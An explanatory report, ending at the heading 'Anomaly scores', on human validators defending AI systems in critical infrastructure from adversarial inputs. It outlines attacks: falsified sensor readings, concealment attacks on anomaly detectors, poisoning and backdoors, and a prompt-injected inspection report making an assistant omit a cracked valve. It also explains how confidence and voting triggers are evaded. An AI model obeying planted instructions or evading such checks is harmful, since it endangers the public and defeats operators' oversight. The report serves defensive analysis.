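# Human checks against attacks that fool AI systems in critical infrastructure

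## What does it mean to fool an AI system in critical infrastructure, and what can a person check?

Critical infrastructure is the services that a society cannot easily do without, such as electric power, drinking water, transport and health care. The organisations that run these services use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret sensor readings, camera images, network traffic and text, and some let its output control equipment directly. An attacker can exploit this with an *adversarial input*, which is crafted or altered to make an AI system give a wrong output. One defence is a *validator*, a person who must approve the output, or can intervene, before it takes effect. The main alternative is a *technical filter*, an automatic check that blocks, corrects or flags suspect inputs or outputs. How much a validator can help depends on what the attacker has changed and what the person can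 compare it with.

### A water plant, from sensor to pump

The Hwaseong water treatment plant in South Korea shows how few steps can separate a sensor reading from an action. *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a pilot that K-water, a public company, completed there in April 2022. Sensors measure the quantity and quality of the water, a supervisory system collects the readings, a model that K-water trained on about three years of data computes control values, and the system switches equipment such as pumps on or off. According to K-water (2025), the model runs on a cycle of one to five minutes, and its outputs include valve openings and chemical dosing rates. A summary published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the dosing rates as "minimal". The city of Daejeon began full operation of a similar system in May 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon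 Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*, it doses coagulant, the chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle, while monitoring turbidity (cloudiness), acidity and water temperature.

Suppose an attacker can alter the turbidity sensor's readings before they reach the rest of such a plant. (Neither operator has reported an attack like this.) The river is muddy after rain, and the attacker replaces the true reading with one typical of clear water. The model computes a dose suited to clear water, the pump delivers it, and more particles than usual reach the filters. No software has malfunctioned, and the operator's screen shows low turbidity and a low dose to match. Anyone who drew a jar of river water by hand would see at once that the reading was wrong.

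Engineers call the equipment in this chain *operational technology* (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. A *sensor* measures a physical property. A *controller* compares the measurement with a target and sends a command to an *actuator*, such as a valve, breaker or motor. A *supervisory system*, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), brings data from many sites into a control centre and can send commands back. The *operator display*, or human-machine interface, shows staff the state of the process and lets them change the targets.

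The effect of a false value depends on where in this chain the attacker inserts it. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), a study of automatic attack detectors, notes that falsifying data between sensor and controller can directly alter the control action. In an older plant, falsifying data higher up, on the way to the supervisory system, would mislead the operators and any monitoring software, but the local controller would still use the true value. At a plant like Hwaseong, where the model works from supervisory data and sets the pumps, a false value at either point can change how equipment runs.

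Many uses of AI in critical infrastructure do not involve controlling equipment. According to joint guidance published in December 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, predictive models are found mainly in the operational layers and language models mainly in business networks. The predictive models detect anomalies, forecast maintenance needs and recommend actions. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* lists typical uses by sector: load forecasting in energy, traffic management and vehicle navigation in transport, diagnosis in health care, and leak detection and quality monitoring in water. The list is general and does not count installations.

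### How attackers mislead a model

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) separates *evasion*, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model, from *poisoning*, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. The best-known evasion attacks use altered images or objects. Researchers have made a classifier misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and have misled face recognition with printed glasses frames. The same weakness could affect a camera that watches a substation fence or a model that reads hospital scans.

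The usual condition for an adversarial example of this sort is

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*, while ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the clean input, for instance a photograph written as a list of pixel values, and *d* is the attacker's change, a list of the same length that is added to *x*. The model is *f*, and *f*(*x* + *d*) is its output for the altered photograph. The true label *y* is the correct answer for the clean photograph, which the model would normally give. ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. Researchers measure size in several ways, such as the number of values altered or the largest single alteration. The limit is a proxy for the requirement that the change not alter what a person sees. If *d* is small enough, a person looking at an altered photograph of a stop sign still sees a stop sign, and *y* is still the right answer. This difference between the person's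 judgement and the model's is the reason for showing images to a validator.

A person looking at falsified sensor data sees only what the AI system sees. A turbidity reading, for example, is just a number and doesn't show the river itself. A change from 40 units to 4 is large, but if 4 is an ordinary value at that plant, a person can't detect the change from the number alone. The true label depends on the state of the plant, which the altered reading no longer reflects. To be plausible, the readings must still agree with one another and with their own recent history, which limits what the attacker can do.

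Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, applied this to AI detectors that watch a water network for attacks. The attacker has already disturbed the physical process and looks for a *d* that makes the detector classify the disturbed state as "safe". They tested this on data from a water distribution testbed in Singapore. Replaying old, normal readings worked badly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the values, because the untouched sensors no longer matched the replayed ones. Attacks that respected the learned relations between sensors did far better. Altering 4 of 82 sensors cut the share of attack readings that the detector caught from 0.68 to 0.12. The team also ran its attacks in real time on an industrial testbed, which shows that they are feasible on physical equipment,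 but not how easily an intruder could prepare them in an unfamiliar plant.

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in the material a language model is given to work on. This is possible because the model receives its instructions and that material as one stream of text. For example, a contractor's inspection report might contain a sentence telling the utility's assistant to leave a cracked valve out of its summary. If the assistant only writes summaries, the harm depends on someone acting on them, but an assistant that can issue work orders or change settings can cause harm without anyone else acting.

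Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. The model later makes errors on inputs that nobody has tampered with or, in the *backdoor* variant, on inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. Carroll cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who estimated that corrupting 0.01% of a dataset could cost as little as 60 dollars. They studied datasets gathered from the open internet. To poison a model trained on a plant's own records, an attacker would have to gain access to those records, which is harder and more conspicuous.

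### What a validator can do about it

A validator can carry out three different checks, and discussions of human oversight often run them together.

*Input inspection* means judging whether someone has tampered with the input. It can expose a sticker on a sign, a mask held up to a camera or an odd sentence in a report, but not a change to an image that is too small to see or a false reading within the normal range. It helps against poisoning only if the backdoor pattern is visible or someone inspects the training data. Inspecting that data is a large task, because three years of readings taken once a minute come to more than 1.5 million values for every sensor.

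In an *output check*, the validator looks at the same input as the AI and judges whether the AI's answer fits it. The check can succeed even if the validator doesn't notice the manipulation. If the picture plainly shows a stop sign and the model labels it a speed limit, the validator can tell that the label is wrong without knowing why. Likewise, a person who reads the contractor's whole report can see that the summary omits the valve, provided the report still mentions it. An output check can also reveal a poisoned model's errors, but not their origin. It is useless against the falsified turbidity reading, because the low dose fits the low reading. The validator must also be able to do the model's task unaided, which is reasonable to expect for road signs but much less so for raw network traffic.

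A *cross-check* compares the AI's input or answer with evidence from a separate source, such as a local gauge, a hand-drawn sample, a guard who walks to the fence, or a phone call to the contractor. In principle it can expose the effects of all the attacks described here, as long as a separate source exists and the attacker has not reached it too. Amos (2025), in *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, recommends it for factories, where software can compare a camera's result with torque, pressure or barcode readings and send mismatches to a person. He argues that fooling two or three sources at once is "exponentially harder" than fooling one, but he offers no measurement. Erba and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because their detector missed most of the attack even though 78 readings were accurate and only 4 were false. If the other readings are only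 loosely related to the false one, an attacker can choose a false value that is consistent with them. A second measurement of the same quantity, from a source the attacker does not control, is a much stricter test.

### Counting catches and false alarms

To judge any of these checks, we need to count both kinds of error. The figures below are invented for illustration, but the rates are close to those of the Singapore detector before the attackers began to hide their work.

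| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Clean inputs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All inputs | 107 | 9,893 | 10,000 |

The *catch rate* is the share of adversarial inputs that a person, a filter or the whole system stops, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. The *base rate* is the share of all inputs that are adversarial, here 0.1%. The Singapore data contain a reading every second, so even a 1% false alarm rate would mean more than 14 minutes of false alarms in a clean day.

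The base rate of attacks depends on which inputs are counted. Most systems that involve a person have a *trigger*, a rule or model that decides which inputs the person receives. With a good trigger, attacks make up a larger share of those inputs than of all the inputs to the system. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) that passed the cases it was unsure of to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. This figure doesn't give the share among all the pages the detector processed.

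An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, so a defence has no fixed catch rate. If the catch rate in the table fell to the 0.12 that Erba and colleagues measured, the defence would stop about one of the ten attacks and still raise the hundred false alarms. The same applies to human checks. An attacker who knows that a validator compares each dose with the displayed turbidity has good reason to falsify the turbidity.

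### The record outside the laboratory

Attackers do use adversarial inputs in practice, mostly against identity checks and security software. NIST reports that ID.me, a face recognition service used by several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, showed photographs or videos of others, or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. In the phishing case, the attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did not use the mathematical optimisation that dominates the research literature. This is mildly encouraging for human checks, since people can often see crude changes.

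A limited search of news from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed case of an adversarial input fooling an AI system in a working power, water, transport or health service. Research tends to rely on testbeds. For example, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) builds its attacks from data that a water treatment testbed produced in December 2015.

The news does report ordinary intrusions, some of them destructive. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises roughly forty incidents at industrial organisations that the security firm Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware, but at an Israeli food producer an intruder forced refrigeration valves open and destroyed the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. TechRadar's *Hackers are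 using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* mentions a July 2026 attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Neither article describes an AI system that the attackers had to fool.

An attacker used AI as a tool to break into a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026, a case easily mistaken for an attack on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attacker used commercial language models to plan the intrusion, write malicious scripts and study the documentation of the utility's supervisory system. The attacker tried to get from the office network into the operational technology (OT) but failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the security firm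 Dragos found no evidence that operational systems were compromised.

Silent falsification has precedents without AI. Stuxnet sabotaged nuclear centrifuges and falsified the sensor readings sent back from them. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program with components from 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulations while engineers saw no sign of trouble. Such operations require a detailed understanding of the target, which few attackers have. An intruder who can already write commands to a controller also has little need to deceive a model, though this becomes less true as operators give models more control over equipment. The lack of reported cases involving AI is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a successful falsification could easily pass for a faulty sensor or an ordinary model error. Nobody yet knows how common these attacks are in infrastructure,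 and the catch rates in the research literature are mostly for attacks that researchers designed themselves.

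## Where in the pipeline can a person stand, and is there time?

An operator can place a validator at five points: when engineers train or update the model, when an input arrives, after the model produces an output, while equipment acts on that output, and afterwards. The position determines which checks the validator can make (input inspection, output check or cross-check), how long the process has to wait, and what happens if the validator doesn't respond, which matters in a plant with one person on the night shift.

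### Five positions

Review of training data and model updates is the only point in the pipeline where a person can stop a poisoned model before it runs. A reviewer can compare a sample of the plant's records with laboratory results from the same days, or run the old and new versions of a model on the same data and investigate why their outputs differ. Both checks may miss a backdoor if the data don't contain the attacker's pattern. The review also can't catch readings that an attacker falsifies later. In their joint guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test a system on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic non-production systems, and only then in production. This can take weeks, but the plant can keep using the old version in the meantime, even if the reviewer never answers. That is usually safe, but it can be a problem if the update repairs a known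 weakness or if the plant has changed since the engineers trained the old model.

A validator can also stand in front of the model and inspect suspect inputs that a trigger has held. This suits documents, identity photographs and some medical scans, because the case can often wait and the tampering may be visible. Someone who reads a contractor's report before the language model does can find a planted instruction and phone the contractor. Only the held inputs are delayed, by minutes to a day depending on staffing. Sensor readings are harder to hold because a controller needs a value on every cycle. Holding a reading means giving the controller a substitute, such as the last accepted value, which becomes less accurate as the river changes. The operator must also decide in advance what to do with a held input that nobody reviews, since releasing it after a time limit helps an attacker who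 can wait or fill the queue, and rejecting it can leave a genuine repair order unread.

A validator has the most to work with when approving an output before action, because they can see the input, the model's answer and the proposed action. They can do an output check and, if time allows, a cross-check. The drawback is the number of outputs to review. The model at the Hwaseong water plant runs every one to five minutes, producing 288 to 1,440 sets of outputs a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 9.6 to 48 hours of work a day, so an operator would have to reserve approval for large or unusual changes. If nobody answers, the request can expire and the equipment keeps its last setting. Some designs could instead let the action go ahead when a countdown ends, but this would treat silence as consent, so the validator's approval would no longer be required.

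Under supervision with power to stop, the AI acts without delay while a person watches and can halt it or take over. The supervisor can notice physical effects that don't show in the AI's input or output, such as filters that clog early or a pump that draws more power than it should. But by then the harm may already be under way, and the AI's action stands unless someone reacts. A supervisor who sees only a falsified display is unlikely to react.

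The last check is an audit, in which engineers compare records of what the model received and did with laboratory results, maintenance findings or complaints. They can find manipulation that is too slow or too slight to notice within one shift, such as a month of doses slightly below what the laboratory tests would justify. An audit adds no delay. It can't undo the first harm, but it can limit repeats if someone reads the records. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell which actions came from the model.

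### The time condition

A validator who supervises a system can prevent harm only if

*T*(detect) + *T*(review) + *T*(act) < *T*(harm).

*T*(detect) is the time from when the false input reaches the system until a person learns that something may be wrong. *T*(review) is the time that person needs to decide what to do, and *T*(act) is the time needed to carry out the decision, including any walking, phoning or valve-turning. *T*(harm) is the time from when the false input reaches the system until the damage is done.

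If the validator reviews the input before the system acts, a false input has no effect while it waits, but the process still needs a decision. *T*(harm) is then how long the equipment can operate safely without one. Detection time is close to zero because the system itself sends the case to the validator.

The table shows this for three decisions. The relay and dispatch deadlines are typical engineering values, and the water deadline assumes settling basins that hold water for three hours. The other times are illustrative.

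| | Protective relay | Grid dispatch | Water dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator's position | Approval | Approval | Supervision |
| Detection | 0 | 0 | Up to 2 hours |
| Review | At least 0.2 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Action | 0.05 seconds | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Total | At least 0.25 seconds | 3 minutes | Up to 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Time to harm | About 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
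| Condition met? | No | Yes | Yes |

A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens, or trips, a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a line touching the ground. The relay and breaker together usually have a few cycles to isolate the fault, and on a 60 Hz grid one cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds. A person takes about 200 milliseconds just to react to a light, so nobody can approve a trip in time. People can still approve the relay's settings beforehand and study its records afterwards. If an AI system only proposes new settings and a conventional relay does the tripping, there may be hours for approval.

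In grid dispatch, an operator tells power stations how much to generate, and many operators recalculate this every five minutes. Suppose a falsified load forecast leads an AI system to recommend too little generation. A validator can compare the forecast with the present load and the weather in two minutes. If the validator also has to phone two power stations, and the calls take six minutes, the deadline passes and the last instruction stays in force. The grid's automatic controls can absorb the gap between generation and load, but only for a while.

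For water dosing, detection takes nearly all the time. In the example from the previous section, an attacker makes muddy river water look clear and the plant adds too little coagulant. If staff test a hand-drawn sample every two hours, they find the discrepancy after two hours at worst, with half an hour to spare. If they test every four hours, they may be too late however quickly they decide. The action takes 20 minutes because staff must both raise the dose and hold back the water that has already passed the dosing point, which the higher dose doesn't treat.

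Security monitoring is unlikely to shorten the detection time enough. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) describes a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. They reported that 41% of incidents in industrial control systems and operational technology (OT) were detected within 24 hours. Most of those were ordinary intrusions and ransomware, and security staff have less to find when a reading is falsified. A plant with three hours to spare therefore needs a check on the water itself.

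Engineers can also lengthen the time before an attack causes harm. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), Michael Hoffman, who wrote a separate SANS report on AI threats to OT, recommends placing several checks between the AI and the controller. The checks would reject values outside equipment limits, cap the speed of change, flag anything outside the normal range and require a person to sign off safety-related changes. Suppose a false reading would cut the coagulant dose from 40 to 20 milligrams per litre. If the dose can change by at most 2 milligrams per litre each hour, it takes ten hours to fall that far, and the water treated in the first hour is only slightly under-dosed. The cap also slows the plant's response to a real change in the river, so the operator can't make it too strict.

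Whether a person has time to intervene depends on the action, and one plant can have both fast and slow actions. The Hwaseong model sets valve openings as well as doses. A person has hours to correct a dose, but closing a large valve too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge through a pipe within seconds, far too fast for a person to intervene.

### How nuclear regulators treat fast operator actions

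The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on this problem since the 1970s. A nuclear safety analysis *credits* an operator action when it relies on a person to perform it. In its guidance for reviewing such analyses, the NRC expects the plant's owner to show that operators have more time than they need, and that they can act correctly and reliably in the time available (NRC, 2016). The owner estimates the time for each part of the task separately, such as acknowledging the alarm, choosing the procedure and starting the pump, and accounts for diagnosis, communication and travel.

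The analysis also needs a margin, which one method acceptable to the NRC sets at the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the NRC's staff review the action more closely, and the owner should validate the estimate with at least two methods. The dosing example would leave exactly 30 minutes, and the dispatch example far less. Actions that leave less than 30 minutes are not banned, and those that leave more still need evaluation. The owner then runs crews through the event on a real-time simulator. Each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. If the manual strategy fails, the NRC tells the owner to consider automation.

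After a small pipe break at the Salem Unit 2 reactor, operators would have to switch the emergency cooling system from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank ran low. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the owner introduced a new procedure that assumed the operators' part would take 11.3 minutes. The NRC found the change inadequately justified. In the hardest case, a valve would fail to close automatically, and the owner's simulator couldn't model that failure, so no crew had practised it under timed conditions. The owner had also left operator errors out of its estimate. The notice restates the NRC's position that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

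Designers in the United States also have an industry standard for such decisions, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes an earlier edition as a basis for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether it must be automated. The 1984 edition, which the NRC quotes in its notice, let an operator perform an action only if one mistaken manipulation would not push the plant past its design requirements. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers manual actions with a time limit.

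The response times in the standard have a debatable basis. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the NRC against relying on the standard to settle Generic Issue B-17, because the technical basis was not available for review, as the committee recalled in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). NRC guidance also warns that the times were validated with analog controls and may not be accurate for digital ones. An operator who wants to know how long a validator takes would do better to measure it at the plant.

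NRC's *Item B-17* considers whether nuclear plants should automate some urgent actions that they left to people. In a 1982 assessment, the agency assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic safety controls. The NRC described the uncertainties in the analysis as very large. It eventually closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training, simulators and emergency procedures.

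Nuclear practice carries over only partly to AI validators. The crews in these analyses respond to a real emergency, mostly with instruments they can trust. A validator facing an adversarial input must first work out whether the readings are true, which may take longer, and the nuclear figures don't show how often people get that right. One NRC criterion does transfer well, which is that the owner's time estimate may rely only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event. For a falsified turbidity reading, that excludes any review based on the same sensor's display. The preference for automatic protection also transfers if the protection is separate from the AI. When a person is too slow to stop a dangerous command, the plant needs a fixed limit that the model can't override.

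### What the joint guidance recommends

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their December 2025 guidance with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber security agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort uses of AI by the *Purdue model*, which arranges a plant's devices and networks in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The examples of AI use in the table come from the guidance, and the last column applies the five positions to them.

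| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use | Where a validator fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for models | Cross-check with a separate reading |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a safe state | Review of updates, audit |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | Approval of the response to an alert |
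| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Approval |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of OT and office data | Review of held inputs, approval |

Higher up the table there is usually more time. In a fictional example from the agencies, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A validator who doubts such a prediction can send someone to measure the vibration and repeat the measurement a week later. For systems that only advise, the agencies suggest passing the recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, which includes a person.

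They are more wary of AI that influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise limiting active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

Where an AI system does update control logic, the agencies recommend three triggers for human intervention: safety thresholds, alternative sensor output and state changes. They don't work these through for particular attacks, but the turbidity example shows how they differ. A safety threshold might require approval for any dose outside a set range, but the attacker can avoid it by choosing a false reading that leads to a low dose within that range. An alternative sensor, such as a second turbidity meter on its own cable, would give a different reading and bring in the validator whatever the dose. A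 state change might be the switch from normal to storm operation. Requiring approval for that switch helps if the attacker is trying to force it, but not if the attacker is hiding a storm, because then no switch occurs to trigger the request.

The agencies want OT teams to train in checking AI outputs against alternative sensors, such as those for vibration, temperature or voltage, and against their own senses. This practice also preserves the manual skills that staff may lose when they rely on AI.

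Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. These thresholds work well against drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. They are weaker against an attacker who falsifies the data the plant uses to calculate the AI's performance. If false data makes the water appear clear, a low dose looks like good performance.

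The guidance is voluntary, and any binding duties come from other rules. Several security vendors contributed to it, along with BP and Australian infrastructure organisations. It gives no measured catch rates or review times, so an operator can use it to help decide where to put a person, but not to predict how many attacks that person would stop.

### Where operators put people now

AI systems that can act on equipment are already common enough to matter. Help Net Security reports from Hoffman's SANS survey that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% can send data or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud, and respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. This is partly because such a system usually combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation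 vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. An organisation that doesn't know can't tell whether its staff are approving the AI's outputs or only watching their effects.

A second survey supports this, though its sponsors sell OT security products. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly change a physical process, disturb a safety system or interrupt operations. Without such a map, nobody can work out the time condition for each decision.

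The automatic dosing systems at Hwaseong and Daejeon put a person mainly in the supervising position. That is defensible when staff have hours to respond, as long as they regularly compare sensor readings with samples taken by hand. On the power grid, CISA and ASD's ACSC mention vendors whose operator-facing products include models that predict frequency dynamics. The person stays in the approving position if the product only displays a prediction, but not once the vendor connects the prediction to a controller.

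### What takes over when the AI stops

When a validator rejects an output, stops the AI or doesn't answer, something else has to run the process. The simplest fallback is to hold the last accepted setting. This is often harmless for a few minutes, but a fixed coagulant dose becomes wrong as soon as the river's water quality changes.

The plant can also return to conventional automation, such as a formula that calculates the dose from flow and turbidity. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend failsafe mechanisms that revert either to this or to manual operation. Conventional automation protects against a poisoned model but not against the false turbidity reading, because the formula would use the same number and give a similar dose. The validator must therefore find out whether the model or the sensor is at fault before choosing this fallback, or switch to a separate sensor when choosing it.

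A *safe state* is a condition chosen in advance in which the equipment can do little damage, such as a closed valve or a stopped turbine. It is the natural choice when harm is seconds away. But a city without water or a hospital without power is not safe, and an attacker who can trigger the safe state at will can use it to interrupt service. The safe state gives the operator time, but the operator still needs a way to resume service.

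That leaves manual operation, in which staff set pumps and valves themselves. In the 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% considered their organisation fully capable of running critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours without centralised control. According to Help Net Security, another 34% considered their organisation partially capable and 40% didn't know. The question was about losing the central control system, which is worse than losing one AI model, because a plant that switches off its dosing model may still have working displays and remote controls.

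The figures are also self-assessments, and it is unclear how well the respondents know the manual work. Help Net Security describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* describes them as IT and security professionals. The large share of "don't know" answers fits the second description better. In the 2023 survey, according to the SANS Institute, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two results don't show a decline, because having a plan is easier than sustaining production for two days.

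Two days may not be enough. The SANS Institute (2025) found that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to remediate fully. Equipment can often return to normal control before repairs are finished, but an operator who suspects that a model has been poisoned may have to work without it while engineers trace the bad data, retrain the model and test it again. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues for making operational resilience a central objective of US policy on AI security.

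Rehearsing manual operation is the most direct way to find out whether it would work. SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. According to security leaders in its 2026 survey, plant managers and frontline staff were required to take part in only 58% of tabletop exercises, compared with 83% for the company's IT security team. The survey sampled fewer leaders than practitioners.

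## Which inputs should be sent to a person?

An operator who can't have a validator check every input needs a trigger that selects some of them. The main kinds select an input when the model's confidence in its answer is low, when several models disagree, when the input looks unusual, or when a learned prediction indicates that a person would do better than the AI. Attackers can avoid some triggers much more easily than others. All of them raise false alarms, and because attacks are rare, false alarms make up nearly all of the validator's work.

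### Low confidence

A classifier usually assigns a probability to each possible answer. A model that monitors a substation fence might assign 0.93 to "animal", 0.05 to "person" and 0.02 to "vehicle". The highest probability is the model's confidence. The simplest trigger sends an image to a human validator when this confidence is too low.

How low is too low depends on what errors and reviews cost. The standard answer is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. In the version that Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a referral costs *c*, which is less than 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the model's top answer is right, acting on that answer costs 1 − *p* on average. The system should therefore refer the input when

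1 − *p* ≥ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≤ 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.2, the system acts on its own answer only if the probability is above 0.8. An operator can find *c* by dividing the cost of a review by the cost of an error. If a review takes 2 dollars of staff time and an average error costs 200 dollars, *c* is 0.01, and the system should refer every image with a confidence of 0.99 or less to a person, including the one of the animal at the fence.

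This assumes that the validator is always right. If the validator errs with probability *e*, the expected loss from a referral is *c* + *e*, not *c*. With *c* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.05, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.94, because above 0.94 a referral adds more expected loss than it prevents.

The rule also works with other kinds of cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of referral vary from input to input, which suits an operator who can check some inputs by glancing at a picture but must drive to a remote substation at night to check others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form in which the system refers an input when the expected loss, however it is measured, reaches the cost of referral. A water plant could use this to treat a dosing error of 20 milligrams per litre as far worse than an error of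 1.

Chow's rule is optimal only if *p* is the true probability that the answer is right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that this probability is hard to estimate with deep neural networks, and their method only has to determine whether *p* is above the threshold. With either approach, the system learns from ordinary inputs, but an attacker picks inputs that the model gets wrong, and its confidence on those inputs no longer indicates its accuracy.

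Attackers can also aim directly for high confidence. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, used a well-known attack method with a setting for how strongly the model must favour the wrong label. At the lowest setting, the changes to handwritten digits were almost invisible. At a higher setting the distortion was clear, and at the highest the digit's shape could disappear. A person may therefore notice a high-confidence attack more easily, but a system that sends only low-confidence inputs for review would not show them the image.

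An attacker can falsify a sensor reading without making the model less confident. If the attacker changes the turbidity reading from 40 units to 4, the model confidently computes the usual dose for clear water, because nothing about the input is ambiguous.

Confidence triggers are still worth keeping because they catch many ordinary errors, as long as the operator doesn't count on them to stop a careful attacker. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) criticise an attack study that gave the classifier no "don't know" option, although some of the study's altered images were ambiguous even to people. They consider the option essential for authentication, such as controlling access to a building.

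### Disagreement among models

An attack built against one model often fails against another that does the same job. Song and colleagues used this in a defence for driver-assistance systems that read road signs. Manufacturers tend to install the same model in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, extract the model and design stickers that fool every car. In the proposed defence, each car's computer makes its own set of variants of the factory model. For each one, it adds random changes to the model's parameters and retrains the result on the original training data. Making 20 variants took about 45 minutes on a small computing board.

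Each copy then classifies every sign. If enough of them agree, the system acts on the majority's answer. Otherwise it treats the sign as a possible attack and asks a person to label it. At the strictest setting, the system asks a person if even one copy disagrees.

The team tested the system on more than 50,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes, as well as on handwritten digits and small photographs of animals and vehicles. Attacks on the factory model also fooled a single newly trained model 7% to 17% of the time, so replacing the model would not have been enough. The trigger caught about 50% of attacks with three copies and more than 90% with 20. Many of the attacks it missed did no harm. In a preliminary test with 20 independently trained models, all the models gave the same answer for about half of the attacks, and 99.5% of those attacks had fooled none of them.

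On road signs, at a false alarm rate of 4%, accuracy without an attack exceeded 99%, compared with about 97% for voting without a person. The system defeated nearly all attacks. But no person took part in the experiment, and the team assumed that every referred sign would get the right label. Dropping that assumption makes a large difference. The share of attacks defeated is

*D* × *H* + (1 − *D*) × *M*,

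where *D* is the trigger's catch rate, *H* is the share of referred attacks that the person labels correctly, and *M* is the share of missed attacks on which the copies' majority is right anyway. With *D* = 0.95, *M* = 0.99 and a perfect person, the system defeats 99.95% of attacks. If the person labels only 80% of the referred attacks correctly, this falls to about 81%. Song and colleagues' voting system defeated 98% of attacks on road signs at one setting with no person at all, so referral pays only if people do better than the vote on the signs that cause disagreement.

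The experiment also favours the defence because the team built its attacks against the factory model alone. An adaptive attacker could train copies similar to the car's and search for a sticker that fools most of them. Song and colleagues call the car's copies a "quasi-secret", since an attacker may know how the car makes them, but they didn't measure what such an attacker could achieve.

Voting would suit a substation camera better than a car, because a guard can study a picture of the fence for a minute, while a driver asked to label one clean sign in 25 has perhaps a second or two for each. It doesn't suit falsified sensor data, because twenty copies of a dosing model that receive the same false turbidity reading will compute much the same dose, so no one will be alerted. It also doesn't reliably expose poisoning, because copies trained on the same corrupted records can learn the same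 error.

### Anomaly scores

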